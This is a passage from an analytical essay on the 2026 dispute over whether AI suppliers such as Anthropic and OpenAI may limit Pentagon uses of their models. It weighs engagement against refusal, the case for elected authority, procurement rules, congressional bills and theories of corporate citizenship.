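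If no AI company cooperates, the state might resort to compulsion. Hegseth had threatened Anthropic with the Defense Production Act, and Kahn reported that OpenAI worried the fight could end with the government nationalising an AI company or forcing one to supply it on the government's terms. A company under compulsion would have little say over how its models were used, so even modest influence gained by cooperating would be worth keeping.

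Cooperation could also have the opposite effect, because officials who threaten one supplier and then get the clause they wanted from another may conclude that threats work. Altman said the government had not threatened OpenAI, according to Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026). Yet OpenAI announced its deal within hours of the government punishing a rival, so it did not need to be threatened to understand the risk. Altman also had mixed views on public control. He said it might be better for a government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of work, though he thought this unlikely on the current path. He seems to have worried more about a hostile takeover than about public ownership.

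### Why influence depends on being able to leave

When a firm, organisation or state gets worse, its members can either leave or stay and complain. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Loyalty makes people slower to leave, which gives complaint time to work. Hirschman argued that complaint carries more weight when the people complaining might leave. *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) generalised the framework to political situations ranging from lobbying to armed conflict.

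A supplier arguing with a government is in a similar position. Suppose the supplier objects to a use. Giving up the use would cost the Pentagon an amount *C*, and losing the supplier would cost it *L*. If the Pentagon thinks the supplier will leave with probability *q*, then ignoring the objection has an expected cost of *q* × *L*. It has a practical reason to give way only when

*q* × *L* > *C*

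If the Pentagon would lose 10 units of value by losing a supplier and 3 by giving up the use the supplier objects to, it should give way when it thinks the supplier is more than 30% likely to leave. If a rival's model becomes nearly as good, so that the loss of the supplier falls to 2 units, the Pentagon should not give way even if the supplier is certain to leave. A close substitute therefore weakens the supplier that stays as well as the one that refuses. An official may still find the objection persuasive on its merits, but a supplier that relies on persuasion alone has no more leverage than any other adviser.

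Altman said that OpenAI would switch its models off if the government broke the rules, but not because it disagreed with a lawful military decision. He also said that OpenAI would not take part in mass surveillance even if it became legal, which is a red line like Anthropic's. But he told staff on 3 March that the company did not "get to make operational decisions", according to The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says company doesn’t ‘get to make operational decisions’* (2026), and that they had no say in whether a strike on Iran or an invasion of Venezuela was right. OpenAI therefore has leverage only if the government breaches the agreed limits. Within those limits it can advise the Pentagon, which can ignore the advice without consequence.

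Anthropic's refusal may have helped OpenAI here by showing the Pentagon that an AI company will give up a contract. The government's punishment of Anthropic had the opposite effect, because it showed every other supplier what could happen if they left. When asked whether OpenAI might one day face the same designation in a dispute over what is legal, Altman said he was worried about it. OpenAI therefore had a selfish reason to oppose the designation. If the government can ruin a supplier for leaving, threats to leave are no longer believable, and the engagement view is much weaker.

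The firm-line view also depends on engagement. Anthropic's refusal mattered to the Pentagon largely because Claude was already being used in classified systems. Few officials would have cared if a company that had never supplied the military had announced the same two lines.

OpenAI's staff and users meanwhile put the company under the kind of pressure Hirschman described. Gizmodo reported that before the deal, 96 employees had signed an open letter asking their leaders to "continue to refuse" the Pentagon's demands on surveillance and autonomous killing. After the deal, the alignment researcher Leo Gao called the additional restrictions "window dressing" on a contract that allowed use for all lawful purposes. Aidan McLaughlin, a research scientist, wrote that he did not think the deal was worth it. Some users switched to Claude, which passed ChatGPT to become the most downloaded free app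 in Apple's App Store.

By 2 March OpenAI and the Pentagon had agreed on new wording that ruled out deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. Kahn cites a report in The Atlantic that the use of such data had been one of the main obstacles in Anthropic's talks. Altman called the original deal "opportunistic and sloppy" (Nolan, 2026, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*).

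OpenAI's new wording is some of the best evidence for engagement, because the company was on good terms with the Pentagon and obtained it on a point that had helped cause Anthropic's negotiations to fail. It also supports Hirschman's view that voice needs the threat of exit, since the change came after Anthropic had left and while OpenAI's users were leaving. Nobody outside the talks can say which pressure mattered most, and OpenAI said the wording clarified what both sides already meant. Jasmine Wang, who works on AI safety at OpenAI, wanted independent legal counsel to examine it, according to the Texas television station KVIA.

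One well-known resignation came too late to affect the wording. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics operations teams, announced on 7 March that she had resigned. She accepted that AI has a role in national security but said that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Fortune, 2026). She later called the issue "a governance concern first and foremost" (quoted in eWeek, *OpenAI Robotics Leader Resigns, Says Ethical ‘Lines’ Were Crossed in Pentagon Deal*). Some headlines exaggerated her rank, and The Decoder (2026) corrected its report to say that other people head the robotics and consumer hardware divisions.

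Hirschman worried that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave an organisation, which then loses its best critics. OpenAI reduced this risk by promising not to ask employees to support Pentagon projects against their will, so an objector can leave a project and stay in the company. But the people who do the Pentagon work, and who are best placed to notice misuse, will tend to be those who objected least. The same may be true of suppliers. When Anthropic left, the Pentagon lost the company that had argued hardest about these two uses.

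### When engagement prevents more than refusal

The replacement argument compares the probability that refusal prevents a given use, *b*, with the probability that engagement prevents it, *e*. If all other effects are equal, engagement is better when *e* is greater than *b*.

In the earlier illustration, three rivals decide independently. If each is 50% likely to refuse, the chance that all three refuse (*b*) is 12.5%, so a company with a 20% chance of stopping the use from inside should sign. If each is 80% likely to refuse, *b* rises to 51%, and the same company should stay out.

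This version treats *e* as a fixed number, but engagement can also fail because of rivals. Suppose the company inside catches the forbidden use with probability *c*. The customer then either drops the idea, with probability *d*, or takes it to the three rivals, who all refuse with probability *r*. The chance that engagement prevents the use is

*e* = *c* × [*d* + (1 − *d*) × *r*]

If the company catches 60% of attempts, the customer drops half of those, and each rival is 50% likely to refuse, then *e* is 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.125), or about 34%. That is well above 12.5%, so engagement is the better choice.

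The result depends heavily on *d*. If the customer never drops a use and always tries the rivals, *e* falls to *c* × *r*, or 7.5%, which is worse than refusing. Even a perfect safeguard would then only match refusal, unless engagement also makes the rivals firmer. The usual argument for engagement is that the customer can easily go elsewhere, but this also lets the customer get around the engaged company's safeguards. Engagement needs a customer that will drop a use when a supplier it works with says no, or that finds switching too much trouble.

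One company's decision can also change what its rivals do. The table keeps *c* at 60% and *d* at 50% and varies only how firm each rival is.

| Each rival's chance of refusing if the company refuses | Each rival's chance of refusing if the company engages | *b* | *e* | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 34% | Engage |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 45% | Refuse |
| 80% | 50% | 51% | 34% | Refuse |
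| 50% | 80% | 12.5% | 45% | Engage |

In the third row, one company's signature makes its rivals more willing to sell. The company can easily misjudge this case, because after signing it sees rivals that are each only 50% likely to refuse and concludes that its own refusal would have worked just 12.5% of the time. If it had refused, the chance of success would have been 51%. To justify engagement here, the company would have to catch about 91% of forbidden uses.

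The fourth row is close to what OpenAI hoped for. Companies that see a competitor punished are frightened into selling without limits, but if a competitor has won acceptable terms, they can more safely ask for the same.

The evidence from February is mixed. Altman had publicly supported Anthropic's position earlier that week, and employees of Google and OpenAI were asking their leaders to stand together, so a common refusal was conceivable before OpenAI signed. But xAI's unrestricted agreement, taken literally, put *b* at zero, so any real chance of stopping a misuse from inside would have been an improvement. The Pentagon's interest in OpenAI, however, suggests that it did not consider xAI's model sufficient. If so, a joint refusal by the other companies could still have denied the Pentagon the best tools for a while.

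A company that supplies the military also makes it more capable in all its permitted work, which OpenAI counted as a benefit and opponents of that work would count as a harm. When a safeguard fails, the government carries out the forbidden use with a better model than it would otherwise have had.

### Easy excuses and growing dependence

The replacement argument works only if the seller prevents something. This makes it more demanding than the old excuse that "someone else would do it," which a seller of almost anything can use. A company that sells without any limits has an *e* of zero and can claim at most that its sale made no difference, so the argument does not support an agreement like the one xAI reportedly signed.

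But each company estimates its own *e* and has an obvious reason to do so in its own favor. In classified work, outsiders cannot check the estimate. If every supplier believes that it is more careful than the next one, they will all sell and feel justified in doing so. Wang's request for independent lawyers was a sensible response. A company that relies on the replacement argument owes the public some evidence that its safeguards work, or at least an assessment by somebody who doesn't profit from the contract.

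Some people would refuse to decide the question by comparing outcomes. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who is offered a job in chemical and biological weapons research and knows that a more zealous man will take it if he declines. Comparing outcomes suggests that George should accept. Williams thought that this reasoning ignored George's integrity, the connection between a person's actions and his deepest commitments. A defender of engagement can reply that people under surveillance gain nothing from a company's integrity. This is a good defense of a company but a weaker defense of the people who work there. OpenAI partly conceded this when it let its employees opt out.

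The harder objection is that a supplier that depends on its customer will hesitate to offend it, so its *q* falls just when its complaints should begin to matter. OpenAI's answer is that it could easily give up a few million dollars. But a designation could also cost a supplier its business with every company that works for the Pentagon, and Altman had already admitted to worrying about one.

Insiders can also talk themselves into staying. Hirschman noticed this among American officials who disliked the Vietnam War but did not resign. The worse a policy becomes, the more important it seems for reasonable people to stay, so a change that ought to make them leave becomes another reason not to. A company can protect itself to some extent by announcing in advance what would make it leave. Altman did this for broken rules and for mass surveillance, although "mass surveillance" is vague enough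 that people at the company could still disagree about whether it had occurred.

In the inequality above, a supplier gains influence as it becomes harder to replace (as *L* rises). But a government that cannot do without a supplier also has more reason to stop it from leaving, as Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic showed. In February 2026 OpenAI's contract was small and new, and either side could have ended it with fairly little disruption. If the Pentagon comes to run much of its classified work on OpenAI's models, OpenAI will have more influence, but the government may no longer be willing to let the company leave.

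## The case for leaving the decision to elected government

Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how a supplier should influence the government's use of its models, but both assumed that suppliers should have some influence. Supporters of the state-authority view reject that assumption, but they differ on which public institution should decide. The Pentagon's leaders favor the executive branch. Several academics and policy analysts would leave the decision to legislatures and public debate, because they trust neither the companies nor the executive.

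The disagreement between the executive and legislative versions of this argument matters most when the law permits something that much of the public would reject. Under the executive version, the military may do whatever the law has not forbidden, whereas under the legislative version, Congress has a reason to close the gap in the law.

### Giving the decision to the executive

The fullest official statement of the executive version is Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026, which the Department of War (2026) issued as its AI strategy. Hegseth ordered the armed forces to become "AI-first" and wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment", meaning the risk that a model does not do quite what its users intend. He wanted the newest models in military use within 30 days of their public release, and he set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that could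 waive any requirement not found in a statute.

Hegseth treated suppliers' usage policies as another barrier. He wrote that the Pentagon must use models free of policies "that may limit lawful military applications". He gave the under secretary for acquisition 180 days, until 8 July, to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. He did not explain why the executive is the right body to judge such uses. Emil Michael's general case for military AI was also mostly about speed. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes him as arguing that the Pentagon had long used too little AI and now had to spread it quickly through its whole workforce.

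In Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, Ben Thompson asked what standard should decide which uses are allowed, if not laws passed by an elected Congress. The Pentagon answers to an elected president, but nobody elected Amodei. Thompson shared the worry that AI makes surveillance too easy, but he wanted to address it through new laws and stronger oversight. Under his position, until Congress passes those laws, the executive may do what existing law allows, and a supplier should not add limits of its own.

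### Giving the decision to legislatures

Writers who prefer legislatures object to deciding the issue in contract negotiations. Chatham House observed that officials and companies were using such negotiations to settle the most consequential questions about AI, including whether it may kill without human oversight. States govern nuclear technology, aviation and pathogen research through binding, if imperfect, treaties. They have no such treaty for AI, and the United States and China have shown little interest in creating one.

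Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest*, regarded the contract dispute as normal bargaining, in which the Pentagon may demand products that meet its needs and a company may decline to make them. They objected to the government's threats, but also thought Anthropic's stand was mostly posturing, which might earn customer goodwill worth more than the contract. They argued that Congress should forbid the military to conduct mass surveillance or autonomous warfare if the public finds them unacceptable, and should strengthen the legal protections around procurement if people dislike the government forcing suppliers to give way.

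The law professor Gilad Abiri went further in questioning a company's authority. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (Abiri, 2026) examined the 79-page "constitution" that Anthropic published in January 2026, describing the values it wants Claude to have. The document tells Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But Anthropic told TIME magazine that models for the US military would not necessarily be trained on it. Abiri concluded that the published values played no part in the dispute with the Pentagon, and that the use of AI to choose bombing targets should not depend on the "moral fortitude" of one chief executive.

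Abiri also distinguished transparency from legitimacy, since publishing a company's rules doesn't give people any say in them. Anthropic did seek the public's views in 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans, chosen to represent the population by age, gender, income and geography, to propose principles for a model. Their list overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. A model trained on the public's list showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's, and did equally well on language and reasoning tasks. This is decent evidence that the public and the company would choose different values for a chatbot, but little evidence of what the public would choose for weapons or intelligence work. A panel recruited by a company also has no more power over the government than the company does.

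The Internet Governance Project, a research group at the Georgia Institute of Technology, agrees with much of this analysis but reaches a different conclusion. It argues that developers often know the risks of their models better than governments do, so the law should reinforce companies' safety rules and protect them from retaliation when they resist unreasonable demands. On that view, Congress would protect a supplier's right to refuse certain uses of its models, as well as writing limits of its own.

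None of these writers argues that Anthropic had a duty to sign. A person can think Congress should decide and still accept a company's refusal in the meantime, though Thompson would not accept it.

### Elections as a check on military AI

The argument from accountability is that voters can replace a president, and a president can replace a defence secretary, but the public cannot dismiss a chief executive whose limits turn out to be foolish. AI can also affect how people vote. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll for the November 2026 midterms said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice.

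A ban on autonomous weapons requires someone to decide what counts as autonomous, and whether protecting a ship during an attack counts as defence. In a post that Thompson quoted, Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, argued that people whom voters can remove should settle such questions. His company sells autonomous systems to the military, so he has an interest in the answer, but the questions are hard. The Internet Governance Project wrote that fully autonomous weapons do not yet exist, while Sanders and Schneier described the Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that American ships have carried since the 1980s, as fully autonomous. If careful commentators on the same dispute disagree about that, whoever interprets the contract has a good deal of power over what the military may do.

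But "lawful" also needs interpretation, and the executive does most of it. Voters cannot punish a use they do not know about. Americans voted in the 2008 and 2012 presidential elections while the NSA was secretly collecting their phone records under its own reading of the law. Courts often cannot step in either. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International USA* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to surveillance under Section 702 because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their messages or would do so.

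The executive also writes some of the rules that are supposed to restrain it. The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is an internal document that the department can rewrite without Congress's approval. Hegseth ordered officials to bring all existing AI guidance into line with his January memorandum. A supplier that accepts an all-lawful-uses clause because it trusts those policies cannot be sure they will last.

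Anthropic's defenders also answer that declining to sell something differs from commanding the buyer. Anthropic told the Pentagon that it could not use Claude to watch Americans or build autonomous weapons, not that it could not do those things at all. Luckey's question, whether elected leaders or corporate executives should regulate the military, exaggerates what a supplier does when it withholds one tool.

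A company's refusal is less of a veto when the Pentagon has other tools. In February 2026, Claude was the only frontier model in the Pentagon's classified systems, so Anthropic's refusal came closer to a veto. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies in those systems. Sanders and Schneier add that it had already deployed dozens of open-weight models, which developers have little practical control over because anyone can download the parameters. Any veto Anthropic had was therefore probably temporary.

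That reply weakens the firm-line view, because a refusal that barely obstructs the government also protects hardly anyone. Anthropic's supporters cannot fully rely on both the claim that its refusal is effective and the claim that it does no harm to democratic control.

### Dependence on a supplier during an operation

The Pentagon has a more practical reason for wanting suppliers to give up their limits. A supplier can restrict a model after the military has started using it, which a rifle maker cannot do with a rifle it has delivered. If officers are using a model to sort intelligence during an operation, and the supplier changes its policy or retrains the model to decline requests it used to accept, the officers may have no replacement ready.

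With Claude Gov this could happen only when Anthropic supplied a new version, but the D.C. Circuit still took seriously the worry that a model could be trained to refuse requests. The Internet Governance Project, which mostly sided with Anthropic, also thought the Pentagon could legitimately fear that a built-in restriction might block something it needed to do.

Hegseth's policy makes this danger worse. If the Pentagon must install each new model within 30 days of its public release, it has little time to find out what the developer trained the model to refuse, unless it gets the model early.

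The fighting in Iran showed how much the military already depended on Claude. Abiri cites press reports that US Central Command kept using it as its main AI tool after the president's order of 27 February to stop. The command used Claude inside Palantir's Maven system to assess intelligence and identify targets. The military had built the model too deeply into classified systems to remove it quickly. Anthropic did not interrupt the operation, and the order to stop using Claude came from the government.

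The Pentagon could reduce this dependence without an all-lawful-uses clause. In the same January memorandum, Hegseth told program managers to build systems from replaceable parts, so that another company could swap out a component without the main contractor's help. Contracts can also require notice of changes. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed civilian contract terms that would require suppliers to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days to evaluate a major new version before withdrawing the old one. Suppliers would also have to report certain changes to a model's safeguards that affected lawful use within seven days of identifying them. Terms like these would address most of the worry about suddenly losing a model. They would not help if a model misread a legitimate order as forbidden, which only testing or retraining can fix.

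### The comparison with arms makers

Sanders and Schneier pointed out that tanks, artillery pieces and hand grenades do not come with ethical guard rails. The army decides where to aim a shell, and few people think the manufacturer should have a say. By this analogy, a company that enters the defence market should let the government decide how to use its products, or stay out.

The comparison with a shell maker fits Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons better than its limit on mass domestic surveillance. A shell maker does not choose targets, but it does say which guns can safely fire its shells. Anthropic made a similar objection when it argued that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous weapons. When it argued publicly against mass domestic surveillance, the company was judging the purpose, which arms makers rarely do once they have agreed to sell.

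A general-purpose model also differs from an artillery shell in ways that support Anthropic's case. A shell does one thing, which the manufacturer knows when it signs the contract. A company that sells a model for translation and planning also supplies much of what a surveillance programme needs, whether it wants to or not. Software makers have long limited what customers may use their products for, while arms makers have had little need to.

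Thompson's warning that the state might destroy Anthropic rests on a comparison with nuclear weapons. In January 2026 Amodei said that selling advanced AI chips to China was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". Thompson took the comparison seriously and argued that a company that calls its product a strategic danger on that scale is inviting the state to take control.

The argument is strong against any developer that wants governments to treat AI as a grave danger in export policy but as an ordinary product in procurement. But Thompson conceded that current models are nowhere near powerful enough to rival the US military, so his argument applies to more powerful AI than existed when the government acted. It also doesn't support the clause the Pentagon wanted. A developer that permits all lawful uses keeps nearly all the power that worried Thompson, because it still owns the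 model, trains the next one and decides who else can have it.

The nuclear precedent supports leaving the decision to the legislature. The United States took control of atomic energy after the Second World War through a statute, the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. Congress gave the programme to a civilian commission instead of leaving it with the army, and created a joint congressional committee to oversee it.

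### What the Defense Production Act could compel

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War, to let the president direct private industry for national defence. Its main instrument, the priority order, allows the president or an agency acting for him to require a company to accept a defence contract and fill it before its other orders. A company that complies is not liable to its other customers for the resulting delays. Wilful disobedience is a crime punishable by up to a $10,000 fine and a year in prison.

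The government could most easily defend an order requiring Anthropic to keep supplying Claude on the existing terms and to serve the Pentagon first, since the Act was written for such cases. But that order would have left both red lines in the contract.

Hegseth threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its models without usage limits, which is legally harder than compelling supply with them. Under the regulations for priority orders, a supplier may reject an order if the buyer will not meet its regularly established terms of sale, or if it does not supply the item ordered. Anthropic could argue that its usage policy is an established term because every customer gets one, and that it has never sold Claude for autonomous weapons. The government could reply that Anthropic had already rewritten the policy for the Pentagon several times, so the terms were hardly fixed, and that the software is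 the same whether or not the buyer promises to follow the policy. The second reply is strong for models already delivered. It is unsettled whether "terms of sale" covers what a buyer may do with a product afterwards.

Sanders and Schneier noted that the government might even use the Act to make Anthropic remove safeguards built into the model. This would stretch the Act furthest, because retraining a model looks more like designing a new product than filling an order for an existing one. Anthropic could also argue that the order would compel speech in violation of the First Amendment, since training involves choices about what a model will and won't say. The courts have not settled whether those choices are protected speech. Even a valid order would be hard to enforce, because only Anthropic's engineers could do the work well and officials would struggle to tell a half-hearted effort from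 a technical problem.

The Act also gives legal weight to Amodei's complaint that the two threats were contradictory. To issue a priority order, the government has to find that the contract would promote national defence, and Anthropic could have cited that finding as evidence against the supply chain risk designation.

Supporters of the state-authority view have some reason to prefer the Act to the punishment the government chose. Congress authorised this form of compulsion, the company is paid and stays in business, and a court can compare the order with the statute. The Act also doesn't allow the nationalisation that OpenAI feared. It originally let the president requisition property, but Congress let that power lapse in 1953. Congress must renew most of the remaining powers every few years, so it can regularly specify whether an order may remove a supplier's limits.

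### Procurement rules in December 2026

Hegseth's memorandum still sets the Pentagon's policy. After it came out, LexBlog, which carries commentary by law firms, reported that the Pentagon had not yet published its contract language, and interpreted the policy to mean that only statutes would limit the department's use of AI. A later secretary could withdraw the policy with another memorandum, but contracts signed under it would keep their terms until the parties changed them.

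The civilian side of government moved in the other direction. GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a draft clause proposed in March, would have given the government an irrevocable licence to use an AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the life of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing to produce an output because of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Read literally, the clause would have extended Hegseth's demand to every agency that buys AI through GSA, and it covered refusals by the software as well as promises in the contract.

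The draft would not, however, have required suppliers to retrain a model or alter its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so GSA stopped short of the most extreme use of the Defense Production Act. It would also have let an agency and a supplier agree to revise the licence for a particular order. A company could therefore have kept a red line if it had enough bargaining power to avoid the standard terms.

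Industry objected to the draft's breadth, and GSA published a new version in June. The new version dropped the broad licence and limited the government's use of a model to the purposes and scope of work set out in the contract, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). GSA invited written comments and scheduled a public hearing.

GSA issued the final clause on 28 September. It had narrowed the clause again, to purchases in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into the model or comes out of it, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). GSA also added protections for suppliers' existing intellectual property. MeriTalk's *GSA's New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* reports that the clause has applied to new GSA solicitations since 19 October and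 requires a commercially reasonable way for the government to oversee a model and intervene. The clause is provisional. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes it as a deviation from the normal procurement regulations that agencies can use without waiting for formal rulemaking.

The contrast between GSA and the Pentagon somewhat supports the case for open public processes. After suppliers commented on a published draft, GSA dropped a licence for all lawful uses within about three months. Anthropic negotiated privately with the Pentagon over similar language and lost its place as a supplier. The comparison is imperfect because civilian agencies have less need for secrecy and because the industry was mostly defending its commercial interests, with civil liberties benefiting only incidentally.

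### Bills in Congress

Congress has been working on military AI mainly through the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027, the annual bill that sets defence policy. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) traces most of the AI text to a bill by two senior Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed, which the committee's Republican majority accepted.

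The draft would write the central phrase of Directive 3000.09, "appropriate levels of human judgment", into law. The directive never clearly defined the phrase, and the committee added some specific requirements. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon and to intervene or shut it down, and the system would have to record how it selected targets. The Pentagon would keep a record of failures and near misses. The draft would also forbid using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but the committee did not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting as well.

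These rules are more permissive than Anthropic's limit. A drone that chose and attacked its own targets would violate Anthropic's limit even if an operator was watching and could stop it, because no human had made the decision. The committee's text seems to allow such a drone if it passes the required tests. The office that would run many of those tests faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds. The committee largely endorsed lethal autonomous weapons and urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

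The Arms Control Association found the committee's protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic senators' bills. The committee chose the vaguer text despite a well-documented gap in the law on purchased data, which weakens the expectation that Congress would supply the protections Anthropic had tried to put in its contract. Anyone who believes that elected legislators should decide has to accept that they may choose vague protections.

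By mid-October the full House had passed its own version of the bill (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 22 October, the Center for American Progress urged both houses to include strong limits in the final text (*Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*). The two houses were still negotiating the bill on 28 November (Huber 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*), and members of both parties were trying to add restrictions on chip exports.

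The Pentagon is already planning an Autonomous Warfare Command. A memo published on 3 December set out steps to establish it under a four-star officer by next October, although Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether Congress would back it in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA).

Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January. Lau and colleagues report that the party's plans for oversight include federal agencies' use of AI surveillance tools. Hearings can expose a practice but cannot forbid it, and President Trump can veto any bill that would. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, so if every member voted, they would need up to 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. They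 have a better chance of limiting surveillance or autonomous weapons by attaching the limits to a bill the president wants to sign, usually the defence authorization act.

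## Whether a company has the standing to refuse a government

Until Congress limits how the military may use AI, suppliers have to decide what to sell it. Whether they are entitled to decide on moral grounds is a question of standing. Someone with standing is the right person to make a decision, even if they make it badly. Anthropic could have been wrong about autonomous weapons and still entitled to withhold its model, just as a juror is entitled to vote even if they choose the wrong verdict.

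Scholars have debated such questions for more than 50 years as matters of corporate citizenship, meaning a company's rights and duties as a member of a political community, beyond its duties to owners and customers. Most of them had pollution, factory conditions and charity in mind, so applying their theories to a company that refuses an army's request takes some extrapolation.

### Owners and stakeholders

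The economist Milton Friedman made the best-known case against companies with a social conscience in *A Friedman doctrine* (1970). He argued that a corporate executive works for the owners and should run the business as they wish, which usually means making as much money as possible within the law and ethical custom. If an executive spends more on reducing pollution than the law requires or the company's interests justify, the money comes from shareholders through lower returns, customers through higher prices or employees through lower wages. Friedman called this a tax. In his view, taxing people and deciding how to spend the proceeds are jobs for government, and an executive who does both becomes an unelected civil servant.

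Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives resembles this argument. But Friedman objected to executives spending other people's money against their wishes, so whether his argument applies depends largely on what the owners want. He accepted that people may set up a corporation for a purpose other than profit, such as running a hospital, and that a proprietor may give up his own income for a cause. Anthropic's investors knew about its safety mission when they bought their shares, so Amodei could claim to be acting as they wished. Friedman also thought that much of what companies call social responsibility is self-interest, because it earns them goodwill. If refusing the Pentagon attracted enough customers and staff to pay for itself, he would not have objected, though he might have disliked the moral language.

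Under Friedman's test, a refusal is legitimate if the company's owners would approve of it, provided the company obeys the law and deceives nobody. The test does not oblige a company to sell to the state. In his ideal market, nobody can coerce anyone else and people trade only when both sides benefit. A government that threatens to force a sale violates that principle far more than a company that refuses to sell.

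Some of Friedman's political opponents share his view that corporate social responsibility (CSR) should not replace democratic ways of determining the public interest. *CSR and the Public/Private Divide* (Kampourakis, 2020) discusses one of them, the anthropologist Ellen Hertz, who criticises CSR from a very different position but builds on Friedman's framework.

R. Edward Freeman's *Strategic Management: A Stakeholder Approach* (1984) widened the group whose interests a company should consider. Freeman defined a stakeholder as any group or individual who can affect, or is affected by, the achievement of an organisation's objectives, which includes employees, customers, suppliers and neighbours as well as shareholders. In a later essay, Freeman and William Evan gave the idea a moral basis drawn from Kant, arguing that a company should not treat any of these people merely as a means to someone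 else's profit. On their view, managers have to keep these relationships in balance.

A refusal passes Freeman's test if the company has properly considered everyone the sale or the refusal would affect. People whom a surveillance programme tracks are stakeholders in Anthropic even if they have never bought anything from it, and so are soldiers who might be safer with a better model. But Freeman gave no method for weighing such groups against each other, so two conscientious boards could consider the same people and reach opposite decisions, as Anthropic and OpenAI arguably did. Boise State University's *Who is Milton Friedman* suggests that the contrast between Friedman and stakeholder theory may be exaggerated. That seems right for refusals, since both theories leave the decision with the company and disagree mainly about whose interests it must consider.

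### Companies that do the work of governments

Later theorists thought that companies had already taken over some of the work of governing. In *Corporate citizenship* (2005), Matten and Crane defined the term as the administration of a "bundle" of social, civil and political rights that governments conventionally grant and protect. *Corporate Citizenship; An idea whose time has not come* (2005), a reply in the same journal, called the article provocative but agreed that earlier writers had stretched the term to cover unrelated things.

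In *Corporations as governments*, Matten, Crane and Moon divided the governing of rights into defining a right, administering it and guaranteeing it. When Nike limits working hours in Thailand, it administers a labour right. If the government has no rules or does not enforce them, a company that writes a code and audits factories against it also defines and guarantees the right. The three thought companies mostly administer rights while governments define and guarantee them. They expected new technology to be an exception. Because the issues are new and the consequences unknown, companies make critical decisions about people's rights long before governments regulate.

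The gap in American law on purchased data fits this description well. When Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon build profiles of Americans, it in effect defined a privacy right that Congress had not. But it could not administer or guarantee that right, because it could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

Matten and Crane described what companies do more than they defended it, so they offered no test as clear as Friedman's. The nearest equivalent is whether the company protects a right that the government has left unprotected. Matten and colleagues were also uneasy about corporate power. They saw no problem with a citizens' group running a bus service for disabled people, but a large corporation that dominates such services can use its resources to set the terms on which people get them. Alexandra Frye, a consultant on responsible AI, had a similar worry about the Anthropic dispute.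 In *Dystopian Futures* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she concluded from the separation of powers that no institution, whether a company or a military department, should decide alone which limits apply.

Andreas Scherer and Guido Palazzo asked what would make a company's political role legitimate. *Corporate Legitimacy as Deliberation* (Palazzo and Scherer, 2006) argued that a company can no longer rely on obeying national law and meeting settled expectations, because national governments have become less effective and people's values have diverged. It needs moral legitimacy, meaning that people judge its conduct to be right and not merely useful or familiar. *Toward a Political Conception of Corporate Responsibility* (Scherer and Palazzo, 2007) defined the company as a political actor, drawing on the philosopher Jürgen Habermas's view that a rule is valid only if everyone it might affect could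 agree to it in rational discussion. On this view, a company should defend its political positions openly to the people they affect, and give up a position if those people have better arguments against it. *Managing for Political Corporate Social Responsibility* (Scherer, Rasche and colleagues) focused on companies that provide public goods when the authorities can't or won't.

By this standard, Anthropic did fairly well on openness and badly on participation. Amodei published both limits with his reasons, and the Pentagon and many others attacked them in public. But the company had set the limits in private contracts, and the people they were meant to protect had no part in setting them. The public is also not well prepared for such a discussion. *The Anthropic Pentagon Standoff and the Limits of Corporate Ethics* (Strover, 2026) cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 72% of American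 adults said they had very little or no understanding of the laws that protect their data.

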